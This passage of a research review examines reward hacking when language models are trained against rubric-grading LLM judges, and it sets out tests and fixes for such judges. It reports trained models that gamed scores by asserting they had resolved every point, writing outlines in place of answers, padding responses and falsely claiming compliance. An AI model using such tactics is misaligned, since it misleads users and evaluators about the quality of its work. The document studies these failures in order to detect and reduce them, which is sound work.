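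The researchers then had the same judge regrade the 3,082 flagged responses. The new prompt told it not to give credit for such claims alone, and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score for all 4,096 responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, which means the regraded responses lost about 0.57 each on average.

Nearly all of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the average to 0.422. A program that then checked the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. Qwen3-32B could therefore tell a claim from a derivation when its prompt drew attention to the difference. The original prompt was part of the problem, because it required only true or false for each criterion, without an explanation.

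Wang, Shi and colleagues recommend replacing the imitation stage with one in which the model writes its own responses and learns from the probabilities that the larger model gives to each possible next token. After the same second stage, the search flagged only 1.7% of the model's responses. Regrading lowered its average score from 0.894 to 0.889, but the judge regraded only the flagged responses, so the average could hardly have fallen further.

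In another run, the larger model was told to write a complete answer, with no mention of maximizing the score. The baseline then learned to write instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked to explain why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it gave a response that included advice to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance. The response did neither and scored 30 out of 30. After 896 steps, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the responses as such outlines, though the rule can also catch genuine step-by-step advice. Regrading lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362.

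Most of the larger models that Alaofi and colleagues tested had resisted such a claim, but the claim was one fixed sentence among random words. These responses were fluent and on topic, and training tries many phrasings and reinforces those that raise the score.

### How selection favors bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

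score = true quality + bias + noise.

True quality is the score the text deserves. Bias is extra credit for features that do not make the text better, and noise is random variation.

Suppose the shop's writing program produces eight drafts. Four are plain, with true quality scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 10. The other four have the same true scores but also assure the customer that the reply resolves every point, and the judge adds 2 points for that claim. If the judge's scoring has no noise, it gives the plain drafts 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the others 5, 6, 7 and 8.

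If the shop keeps the four highest-scoring drafts, their scores are 8, 7, 6 and 6. Their average quality is 5.25, compared with 4.5 for all eight, so selecting by the judge's scores improves quality somewhat. But three of the four contain the empty assurance, compared with half of the original eight, and the average bias rises from 1 point to 1.5.

Training repeats this selection many times. In a common method, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above average more likely. Because adding an assurance may be easier than raising quality from 6 to 7, most of the gains in score can eventually come from bias. Noise does not build up in the same way, because a draft that scores well by luck has no feature the model can repeat to score well again. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises through bias while true quality stalls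 or falls.

One undeserved credit can make training encourage a response it would otherwise discourage. Suppose four drafts are scored under the shop's rubric, which has weights of 5, 3 and 2. Two grant the refund and score 0.5 each, one names only the method of payment and scores 0.2, and one only repeats the request and scores 0. The last draft is below the average of 0.3, so training makes it less likely. If the judge wrongly credits that draft with granting the refund, its score rises to 0.5 and the average to 0.425, so training encourages it as much as the two that do grant the refund.

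Fan and Yoon saw the effect over whole training runs. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's medical conversations, once with each of their two judges, and the reward rose both times. Three stronger models graded Qwen3-8B's responses to separate test questions. The scores, which counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed it was, fell as the reward rose. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the size of the effect would vary between runs.

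### Misapplied rubrics and incomplete rubrics

A score can also rise when the judge makes no mistake but the rubric omits something that matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures this separately from errors in applying the rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

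A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
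| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credits were wrong by the panel's standard. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise. In a separate test on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, responses from the model trained with the weak judge eventually got worse. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 in 200 steps and then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

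The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with experts' pass/fail labels, using a measure on which 100 is perfect agreement. The panel's members and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, and GPT-4o-mini about 75. The two training judges differed by only four to six points on ordinary responses but by far more once a model was learning from their scores, so agreement with people on ordinary texts is a poor guide to how reliable a judge will be in training.

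GPT-5.4 also described the reason for each of 53,447 wrong credits. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response implied or left out. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific point, much as in the stent case. Many of these responses therefore contained part of what the criterion required. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors.

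To look for gaps in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel compare the original medical model with the one trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

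The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight was for containing something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The shop's rubric has the same gap if it gives points for a refund, a date and a method of payment but has no penalty for promises the shop can't keep.

However, the prompt without a rubric included instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they probably account for some of the preference for the original model.

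### Making up points with easy criteria

Adding up scores across criteria can itself cause problems, because a response that misses the most important criterion can make up the points on easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this explanation by training Qwen3-4B on medical questions and scoring it on two kinds of HealthBench criteria.

*Coverage* is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which are similar to those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether a response clearly states the need for emergency care. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The responses became about four times as long. The answer to "My baby has a fever" was over 10,000 characters long and failed both physician criteria for that case.

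The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, which has a maximum of 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
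| Remove the key advice | −0.9 |

Specific names raised the reward even without any analysis, while general topic words did not. Removing the key advice changed the reward no more than a harmless paraphrase did. A model could therefore leave out the advice, name one more item and score about six points higher.

The researchers then changed how the criteria were combined without rewording them. When a group of criteria earned points only if the response met all of them, appropriateness after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single overall score, appropriateness was 36.7. Shortening the responses by 42% had almost no effect, so length alone does not explain the loss.

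Adding up the criteria cannot be the whole explanation either. With a single overall score instead of a sum, appropriateness still ended about 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers also added one criterion to the ordinary sum, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the rubrics were incomplete.

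The measured loss depends on the judge model. Appropriateness fell by 28 points in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, 19 in GPT-5.6-luna's, and only 8 in those of a judge from the same family as the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure deserves the most weight because that model's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the 0.65 agreement among physicians.

The effect of training on a judge's scores can differ by domain. On a separate set of general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not establish why it rose in writing.

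### Biases added on purpose

In these studies, the bias was already present in the judge, so nobody knew its exact size. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a test environment in which they add a known bias to the reward. The reward is an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response. They trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for one feature at a time, separately on instruction-following tasks and on medical conversations.

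| Reward in training | Instruction-following score | Health score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary score, no bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

With the bonus for self-praise, both models ended up worse than before training. With the bonus for specific words, the health model still improved, but less than it did without a bonus.

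The researchers also tried bonuses for a particular format and for phrases of blessing. Reward hacking did not appear in two of the eight combinations of feature and task. The researchers suggest that the model rarely produced those features on its own, so training had little to reinforce.

The model learned to exploit a feature sooner if good responses already tended to contain it. On the instruction-following tasks, the specific words were slightly more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, and reward hacking began after about 116 steps. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and hacking began after about 478 steps. Good answers usually contain words from the goal text too, so a model might learn to exploit those words early, although CHERRL did not test this directly.

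CHERRL shows how a bias affects training, but not how large natural biases are, because the researchers chose the size of the bonus. They chose a large one, worth about as much as completing the task, since they counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, by comparison, naming an item raised the medical reward by about 0.07 on a scale up to 1.

### Stronger judges and random criteria

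The results from Mahmoud and colleagues partly support the objection that these findings mostly come from weak judges and fixed rubrics, both of which developers can change. The strong judge made about a seventh as many wrong credits. It also reduced the loss of overall quality, rated without a rubric on a seven-point scale, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some loss remained because a better judge applies an incomplete rubric more accurately but does not add the missing criteria.

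Stronger judges also cost more. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and instead removed a random part of each rubric at every step. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then gains no credit on the steps where that criterion is missing. The judge scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

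Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the model's responses to a separate set of questions. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the full medical rubrics, the score Claude gave it peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave it kept rising, to 72%. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

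| Model size | Subject | All criteria | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains reached 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, but none of these averages was lower than with all criteria. Removing about 60% of the criteria, however, lowered the largest medical model's average by half a point.

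Randomly removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak with all criteria and 16.4 points with half of them removed. GPT-4o-mini also continued to err toward giving credit, often crediting criteria that Claude rejected, while the reverse never exceeded 3.1%.

The method works less well when two criteria express the same requirement. If each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one remains and can keep rewarding the same trick. Grouping similar criteria and removing them together means both are removed half the time. This improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

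Stopping training at the right moment might work as well as removing criteria. The largest medical model peaked at 31.2% with all criteria, which is higher than its later average of 30.1% with half of them removed. But the training judge's score keeps rising, so it doesn't show when the peak has passed, and regular checks by a stronger judge cost money.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

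## How to test a judge for dependence on wording, and how to reduce it

Published error rates come from particular models, prompts and texts, so anyone who relies on a judge should test that judge themselves. A good test changes a text's substance and its wording separately and compares how far the score falls in each case. This test works with any judge that returns a number, because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities.

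### Paired edits

The test has five steps:

1. Choose texts that people have already rated and that meet the goal at least in part. A text that deserves a 0 has no substance to remove.
2. Write two edited versions of each text. One loses the substance but keeps the goal text's words, and the other keeps the substance but expresses it in different words.
3. Have people rate the edited versions without telling them what changed. Keep the text only if their ratings fall sharply when the substance goes and stay about the same when the words go.
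4. Have the judge score all the versions several times, with one version per prompt and no earlier scores in the prompt.
5. Compare the two average falls in the judge's score.

Suppose the parents' association wants to test a judge before it scores councils' replies to the request "Test every primary school's drinking water for lead by June and publish the results." It could use these three versions of one reply:

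- Original: "We tested every primary school's drinking water for lead in March and published the results on our website."
- Substance removed: "We support tests of every primary school's drinking water for lead and look forward to the results."
- Words replaced: "In March we checked the taps at all our schools for five- to eleven-year-olds and put each site's lead reading online."

The original and the version that reports no tests each contain 10 of the request's 14 words, while the reworded version contains 4. If the judge gives the original an 8, the other two scores could follow several patterns.

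| Original | Substance removed | Words replaced | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | The score follows substance |
| 8 | 7 | 5 | The score follows wording |
| 8 | 2 | 5 | The score depends on both |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | The score depends on neither, and perhaps only on the topic |

In the second row, removing everything the council did lowers the score by one point, while removing the request's vocabulary lowers it by three. The difference between the two falls is (8 − 5) − (8 − 7) = 2. The original's score cancels out, leaving the 7 for the empty reply minus the 5 for the real achievement, but the original is still useful because it shows the size of each fall. In the third row, the judge ranks the edited replies correctly but scores a council three points lower for using its own words.

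One reply is not enough. If the difference between the falls in score varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over 50 texts has a margin of error of about 0.6. Scoring a few texts hundreds of times does not replace scoring many texts, because repetition averages out only the judge's random variation.

The edits can also go wrong. A reworded text may become obscure, as when "orange cyprinids" replaced "goldfish", and a text with its substance removed may still hint at it. The human ratings in step 3 should catch most of these cases. Including a harmless edit, such as moving "in March" to the start of the sentence, also shows how much the score changes after any edit at all.

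In *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, Nagl (2026) recommends deciding before the test how much each edit may change the score, so that no one can explain away an awkward result afterwards. In Nagl's list for law exams, a copy of the facts in the exam question must score near zero, an invented legal authority must not earn points, and a defensible solution that differs from the model answer must keep its credit. Padded and reformatted versions are also worth adding, since Google's October guidance warns that judges favor length and formatting.

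A judge that passes these tests may fail them after an upgrade. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that stronger judges are less biased towards long answers but still show some bias, and argues that anyone publishing a judge's results should include tests for such biases.

### Regression on ordinary texts

Edited texts are artificial, so paired edits do not show how much shared vocabulary affects scores in everyday use. For that, a researcher can take a large set of ordinary texts and fit the regression

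S = a + bH + cL + e.

Here *S* is the judge's score, *H* is the human rating, *L* is lexical overlap from 0 to 1, and *e* is the remaining error. The coefficient *c* estimates how much the score rises with overlap among texts that people rated equally. If *c* is 2, a text with an overlap of 0.8 scores one point higher on average than an equally rated text with an overlap of 0.3.

A positive *c* does not prove that the judge is at fault. Human ratings contain errors, and overlap can supply some of the information they lack. Imagine a perfect judge whose score always equals the true substance of a text. Let *r* be the reliability of the human ratings and ρ the correlation between overlap and substance. If the rating errors are random, and we measure substance and overlap in standard deviations, the regression gives

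c = ρ(1/r − 1) / (1/r − ρ²).

This is zero only if the ratings are perfectly reliable or overlap has nothing to do with substance. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays. The reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. With a ρ of 0.5, *c* would be 0.25 if the human ratings came from one such professor and 0.03 if they were the average of all 17. In the first case, the perfect judge would seem to reward shared words even though it ignores them.

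Overlap can also matter legitimately when the goal requires exact words. The regression can miss a real fault if the human raters also gave credit for familiar words, because their ratings would then contain the bias and *c* could be close to zero. It is therefore best to use several raters per text, and to follow up a large *c* with paired edits, which can show whether the words themselves raise the score.

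### Whether the judge follows the criterion

A judge might read the candidate text carefully and still apply its own idea of the goal. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, designed seven checks for this problem. Social scientists use a codebook to define their categories and the rules for assigning texts to them. Definitions differ between projects, so a rally in support of a politician counts as a protest in one codebook but not in another.

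Four of the checks need no human labels, so a researcher can run them before paying anyone to rate texts:

- Valid labels: does the model return only categories that exist in the codebook?
- Definitions: given a definition copied from the codebook, does it name the right category?
- Examples: does it correctly label the codebook's own examples?
- Order: do its labels stay the same when the categories appear in reverse or random order?

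The other three checks use texts that people have labelled. For the exclusion check, Halterman and Keith added a note to a category's definition saying that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and they added a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both are present, so it has to answer correctly in all four combinations of note and sentence. Of the last two checks, one replaces the categories' names with uninformative ones, such as "LABEL_1", and the other swaps the names but not the definitions.

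Halterman and Keith ran the checks on a codebook about political violence in Pakistan, using four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the models did well on the first three checks, but all four changed some labels when the order changed. The two models given the remaining checks did poorly on the elephant check. They also became less accurate when the names were uninformative or swapped, which means they relied partly on the names instead of the definitions.

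One model's answers on other codebooks showed the same weakness. One article had the word "rally" in its first sentence, and the model labelled it as a rally, although the event met the codebook's definition of a demonstration. The model also put a sentence supporting education spending under welfare, a category whose definition explicitly excluded education.

The parents could adapt the swapping check by exchanging the names "Water tested" and "Results published" in their rubric without changing the definitions. The scores should still follow the definitions. These models are small and date from 2024, so the strongest current judges may well pass, but the checks take little effort to run.

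If a judge fails, training can help. After training on about 21,000 labelled examples, Mistral 7B's accuracy on the Pakistani codebook rose from 0.53 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. However, the trained model is no longer a zero-shot judge, and someone has to label the examples.

### Criteria that name observable content

The easiest remedy is to rewrite the criterion as a specific statement to look for in the reply. Vague criteria such as "addresses lead testing" or "takes the parents' concerns seriously" can lead a judge to give the council credit when it only pledged its support. If the criterion is "states that the council has tested the water at every primary school", a reader can check whether the reply says so.

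A simple rubric of this kind is a sensible starting point. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool from the research organisation RAND, notes that a simple rubric-based judge has matched or beaten more complex methods in several domains.

The gains from a task-specific rubric can be large. In *GradeLegal*, one of the studies Nagl reviews, GPT-5 graded German law exams with and without the grading scheme and a sample solution. Adding both raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law, where 1 is perfect. But only 16 of the exams were in public law, and the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. Good rubrics also take a long time to write. For a set of Chinese legal tasks, experts spent about three hours on each task and its rubric.

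A criterion that improves agreement with people may still be easy to exploit. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PReMISE* for general rubrics, which apply to many different requests. One model read a criterion and wrote responses meant to score highly while violating its intent. A second model scored them, and a third, which did not see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring response did violate the intent. The *Verified Fool Rate* is the share of all attempts that scored at least 7 out of 10 and that the third model confirmed as violations.

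To repair a criterion, Roy and colleagues gave a model examples of responses that had wrongly passed or failed. The model could add a rule about what not to reward, cap the score when something essential was missing, split the criterion, or replace an abstract quality with an observable one. They kept a revision only if it lowered the fool rate on separate texts. In the more cautious version, different judges also had to agree with each other roughly as well as before.

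| Rubric | Verified Fool Rate | Agreement between judges | Accuracy in predicting human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Cautious repair | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Repair without regard to agreement | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The cautious repair removed more than a fifth of the successful cheats while barely reducing agreement. Over a third of the attempts still succeeded, though the third model sometimes labeled honest responses as cheats. A majority of the human annotators agreed with 72.7% of its cheat labels.

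The last column barely changes, so a developer who looked only at human preferences would have missed the improvement. Before repair, these rubrics, though specific, had a higher fool rate than some vaguer ones. Roy and colleagues attribute this to specific criteria giving an attacker a precise target. An attacker can easily satisfy "States that the council has tested the water" by lying, but the lie is harder to write if the rule requires the date and the reading for each school.

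When the score serves as a training reward, rewording the rubric may achieve little on its own. Fan and Yoon revised their medical rubrics repeatedly during training, changing 45.2% of the criteria at least once. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B with the finished rubric. Its score on difficult medical questions rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, while the model whose rubric changed during training reached 13.0. One explanation is that each revision corrected the errors the model was making at that stage, and a new model makes different ones.

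### Criteria that reward the wrong feature

A judge can apply a criterion perfectly and still reward wording if the criterion is about wording. If the parents wrote "mentions primary schools, drinking water and lead", the pledge would deserve full marks. Paired edits would then show the score following wording, even though the judge had made no mistake. To check for this, people can score the edited texts against the same criterion. If they also give the empty version a high score, the criterion needs rewriting and a better judge will not help.

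Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, identify nine kinds of defect from experts' comments on 85 rubrics. They call a rubric "hackable" if a response can get a top score by adding keywords, sections or examples without becoming better. One of their example rubrics gives five points for listing at least ten advantages and five for listing at least ten disadvantages, whether or not they are relevant. Other defects include missing criteria, overlapping criteria, and weights that do not match the importance of the requirements.

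To detect such defects before any judge uses the rubric, they had GPT-5.5 play five experts who voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. The *content validity ratio* of a criterion is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2),

where *n* is the number of experts who call it essential and *N* is the size of the panel. It is 1 if all five do, 0.6 if four do and −0.6 if only one does. Aich and colleagues then damaged 60 rubrics written by human experts in controlled ways. Replacing half of the criteria with ones that rewarded surface features lowered the average ratio more than any other kind of damage.

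They also compared these votes with the weights in the original rubrics. Of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, ten tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. On average across all 60 rubrics, a response could fail the lowest-weighted essential criterion and keep 95% of the points. Because the panel was a language model, some of the ten disagreements may be its errors rather than the human experts'.

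Asking a model what is wrong with a rubric worked less well. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the right defect, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases, and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple statistical classifier that used the votes and about 16 related measures identified the defect in 75.0% of the damaged rubrics. But the classifier compared each damaged rubric with its undamaged original, which someone checking a new rubric does not have.

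### Quotations checked by a program

Another remedy is to require the judge to quote the passage that earns each credit, then have a program search the candidate text for the quotation. This catches a judge that invents evidence, and gives anyone who disputes the score a specific passage to discuss. If the program cannot find the quotation, Nagl recommends running the judge again or passing the text to a person. The writer should not lose points, because the grading system made the mistake.

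Nagl distinguishes between whether a quoted passage exists, whether it means what the judge takes it to mean, and whether it justifies the points. The program checks only whether the passage exists. For example, a law student may state a rule in order to reject it, and a judge could quote the rule as if the student had endorsed it.

This makes the check weak against repeated wording in particular. The council's pledge contains the words "test every primary school's drinking water for lead", so a judge could quote them, and the program would confirm their presence. The judge still has to distinguish a request the council supports from something it has done. The program would also confirm quotations from a report with invented readings.

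Telling the judge to find evidence may help more than using a program to check its quotations. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded responses full of empty assurances, the program accounted for very little of the fall in the average score. The program can search a text almost instantly, but the judge has to write a quotation for every credit it gives. This method cannot handle criteria about omissions, such as "makes no promise the shop cannot keep", because there is no passage to quote.

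### The lowest of three scores

Fan and Yoon separate two of the questions that a quotation leaves open. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1. Satisfaction measures whether the response meets the criterion, coverage whether it contains the required information or action, and support whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three:

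ρ = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

Suppose a judge gives the council's pledge 0.8 for satisfaction and 0.9 for support, but only 0.1 for coverage because the pledge reports no tests. The average score is 0.6, but the lowest is 0.1. High coverage is not enough by itself either, because a response that gives the wrong sample size for a medical study covers the requested information but does not satisfy a criterion that requires the correct number.

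The method, *MetaRubric*, also limits the total reward if the response makes unsupported claims elsewhere, and reduces it if the response is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. The table shows how three small models performed after training with MetaRubric. PubMedQA has questions with known answers about medical abstracts, and HealthBench-Hard is a difficult set of medical conversations that GPT-5.5 graded. Ordinary training used GRPO, a common algorithm, with a fixed judge and rubric. The next column gives the best result from three other versions of GRPO.

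| Model | Test | Ordinary training | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | HealthBench-Hard | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

MetaRubric beat ordinary training every time, by as much as 20.4 points, but a different algorithm achieved most of that 20.4-point gain. MetaRubric beat the best alternative by less than 2 points and once did slightly worse. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

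The lowest-of-three rule is also only one part of the method. When Fan and Yoon used the satisfaction score alone and removed the limit on unsupported claims, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard fell by 1.2 points, about half of its gain over ordinary training. A developer can test the rule more directly by repeating the deletion test, in which small judges still gave most of their awards after the required content was deleted.

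The rule requires extra output and makes scores less accurate, because the lowest of three noisy scores tends to be too low. If all three should be 8 out of 10 and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.6, the lowest averages about 7.5. Complete replies therefore lose some credit, and the user has to recalibrate the scale. The three scores also come from the same judge reading the same text, so a judge that mistakes a pledge for an achievement may get all three wrong.

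### Questions for a second reader

A second model can check whether the information is in the text by trying to use it. In MetaRubric, one model writes multiple-choice questions in advance from a reference answer, covering facts that a good response should contain. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, then answers them after reading only the response. Fan and Yoon drop any question that the small model can answer without the response, because a correct answer to it wouldn't show that the response contains the fact.

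The furniture shop could ask a reader, "On which day will the customer get the money?", and offer four days as options, with the correct one taken from its payment records. A reader can answer if the reply says "We will refund the delivery charge on Friday", but can only guess if it just gives an assurance that the shop takes refund dates very seriously. A reply that repeats the customer's words does not help, because those words do not contain the answer.

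After training with MetaRubric, the reader answered 34.9% to 36.9% of the questions about HealthBench-Hard correctly, compared with 31.1% to 33.6% after ordinary training. The gain is modest, and training had rewarded the models specifically for the reader's correct answers. When Fan and Yoon removed parts of the method, they always kept the reader questions, so it is unclear how much the questions contributed to the other results.

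The method needs known facts to ask about, so it works better for a report of a refund date than for an open-ended essay. Somebody also has to write and check the questions for every goal text. The reader treats the text as true, so a false report with an invented date passes as easily as a true one unless the correct answer comes from another source, as the refund date does from the shop's payment records.

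### Judges that use tools

Some claims are easier to check with a program than by reading. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a small judge called ReVeR that can write and run Python code before giving its verdict. In one example, a user asked for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appeared at least 15 times. One response contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR counted them with a program and preferred the correct response in all six runs. A judge that only read the responses preferred the wrong one every time, and when they were shown in one particular order, it wrote that only the wrong one met the requirement.

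ReVeR also prevents style from making up for a missing requirement. It divides the rubric into hard rules, which a response meets or fails, and principles, which it scores from 0 to 100. The total is

score = (number of hard rules met) + (average principle score) / 101.

The principles can add at most 100/101 of a point, which is less than the 1 point for meeting a hard rule. If the shop's hard rules are the refund and the date, a beautifully written draft without the date scores at most 1.99, and a clumsy draft that meets both rules scores at least 2. The drawback is that all hard rules count equally, so missing a trivial one lowers the score as much as missing the refund.

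Across 11 sets of response pairs, the two versions of ReVeR picked the response people preferred an average of 68.1% and 69.1% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the best other rubric-based judge. These figures combine the effects of the tools, the rubrics and the training. ReVeR's advantage was largest on tasks with explicit instructions, where counting and format checks are most useful.

Liu and Wang also used several judges to train a model to follow instructions. When the judge was Rubric-ARM, which only reads, 56 of the trained model's 541 responses to an instruction-following test explicitly claimed to have complied, compared with one before training. The model's average score on that test fell from 77.0 to 73.8, while its score on a general chat test rose from 52.9 to 62.0. When the judge was ReVeR, at most two responses made such a claim.

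The tools may explain part of this difference, since a claim to have met a word limit does not change a program's word count. But a lack of tools does not always lead to self-praise. A model trained with Rubric-RM, another judge without tools, made the claim only once.

A program that sees only the response cannot tell whether a council tested its water. To find out, the judge would need a tool that opens the council's website and compares the schools listed there with an official register. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, checking the actual state of a system nearly eliminated false completions, but such a check takes time to build and works only where records exist.

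### Human review of high scores

When the main risk is undeserved credit, people can review high-scoring texts. Nagl recommends also flagging scores near the pass mark, texts that contradict themselves, and credits whose quotations failed the check, however confident the judge was.

In another study that Nagl reviews, by Karp and colleagues, a language model graded three AI-written judgments from a Polish legal exam, using the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors and given them 8 to 37 points. A review limited to low or borderline model scores would have missed all three.

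How much people need to check depends on the judge. In the earlier batch of 600 replies, the shop's judge passed 366, 87 of them wrongly. Employees who read all 366 would find that about one in four should have failed. They would miss the 31 good replies that the judge failed, so the shop should also check a sample of the failures. For one calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined system was as accurate as human graders.

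Reviewers can also repeat the judge's mistake. People tend to move towards a grade they have already seen, so Nagl suggests that reviewers form their own view before looking at the model's. That takes longer than approving a proposed score, and it is still unclear how often experts would notice a confident but wrong grade. A shop can test its employees by slipping some of its edited texts, which keep the customer's words but lack the substance, into the replies they review.
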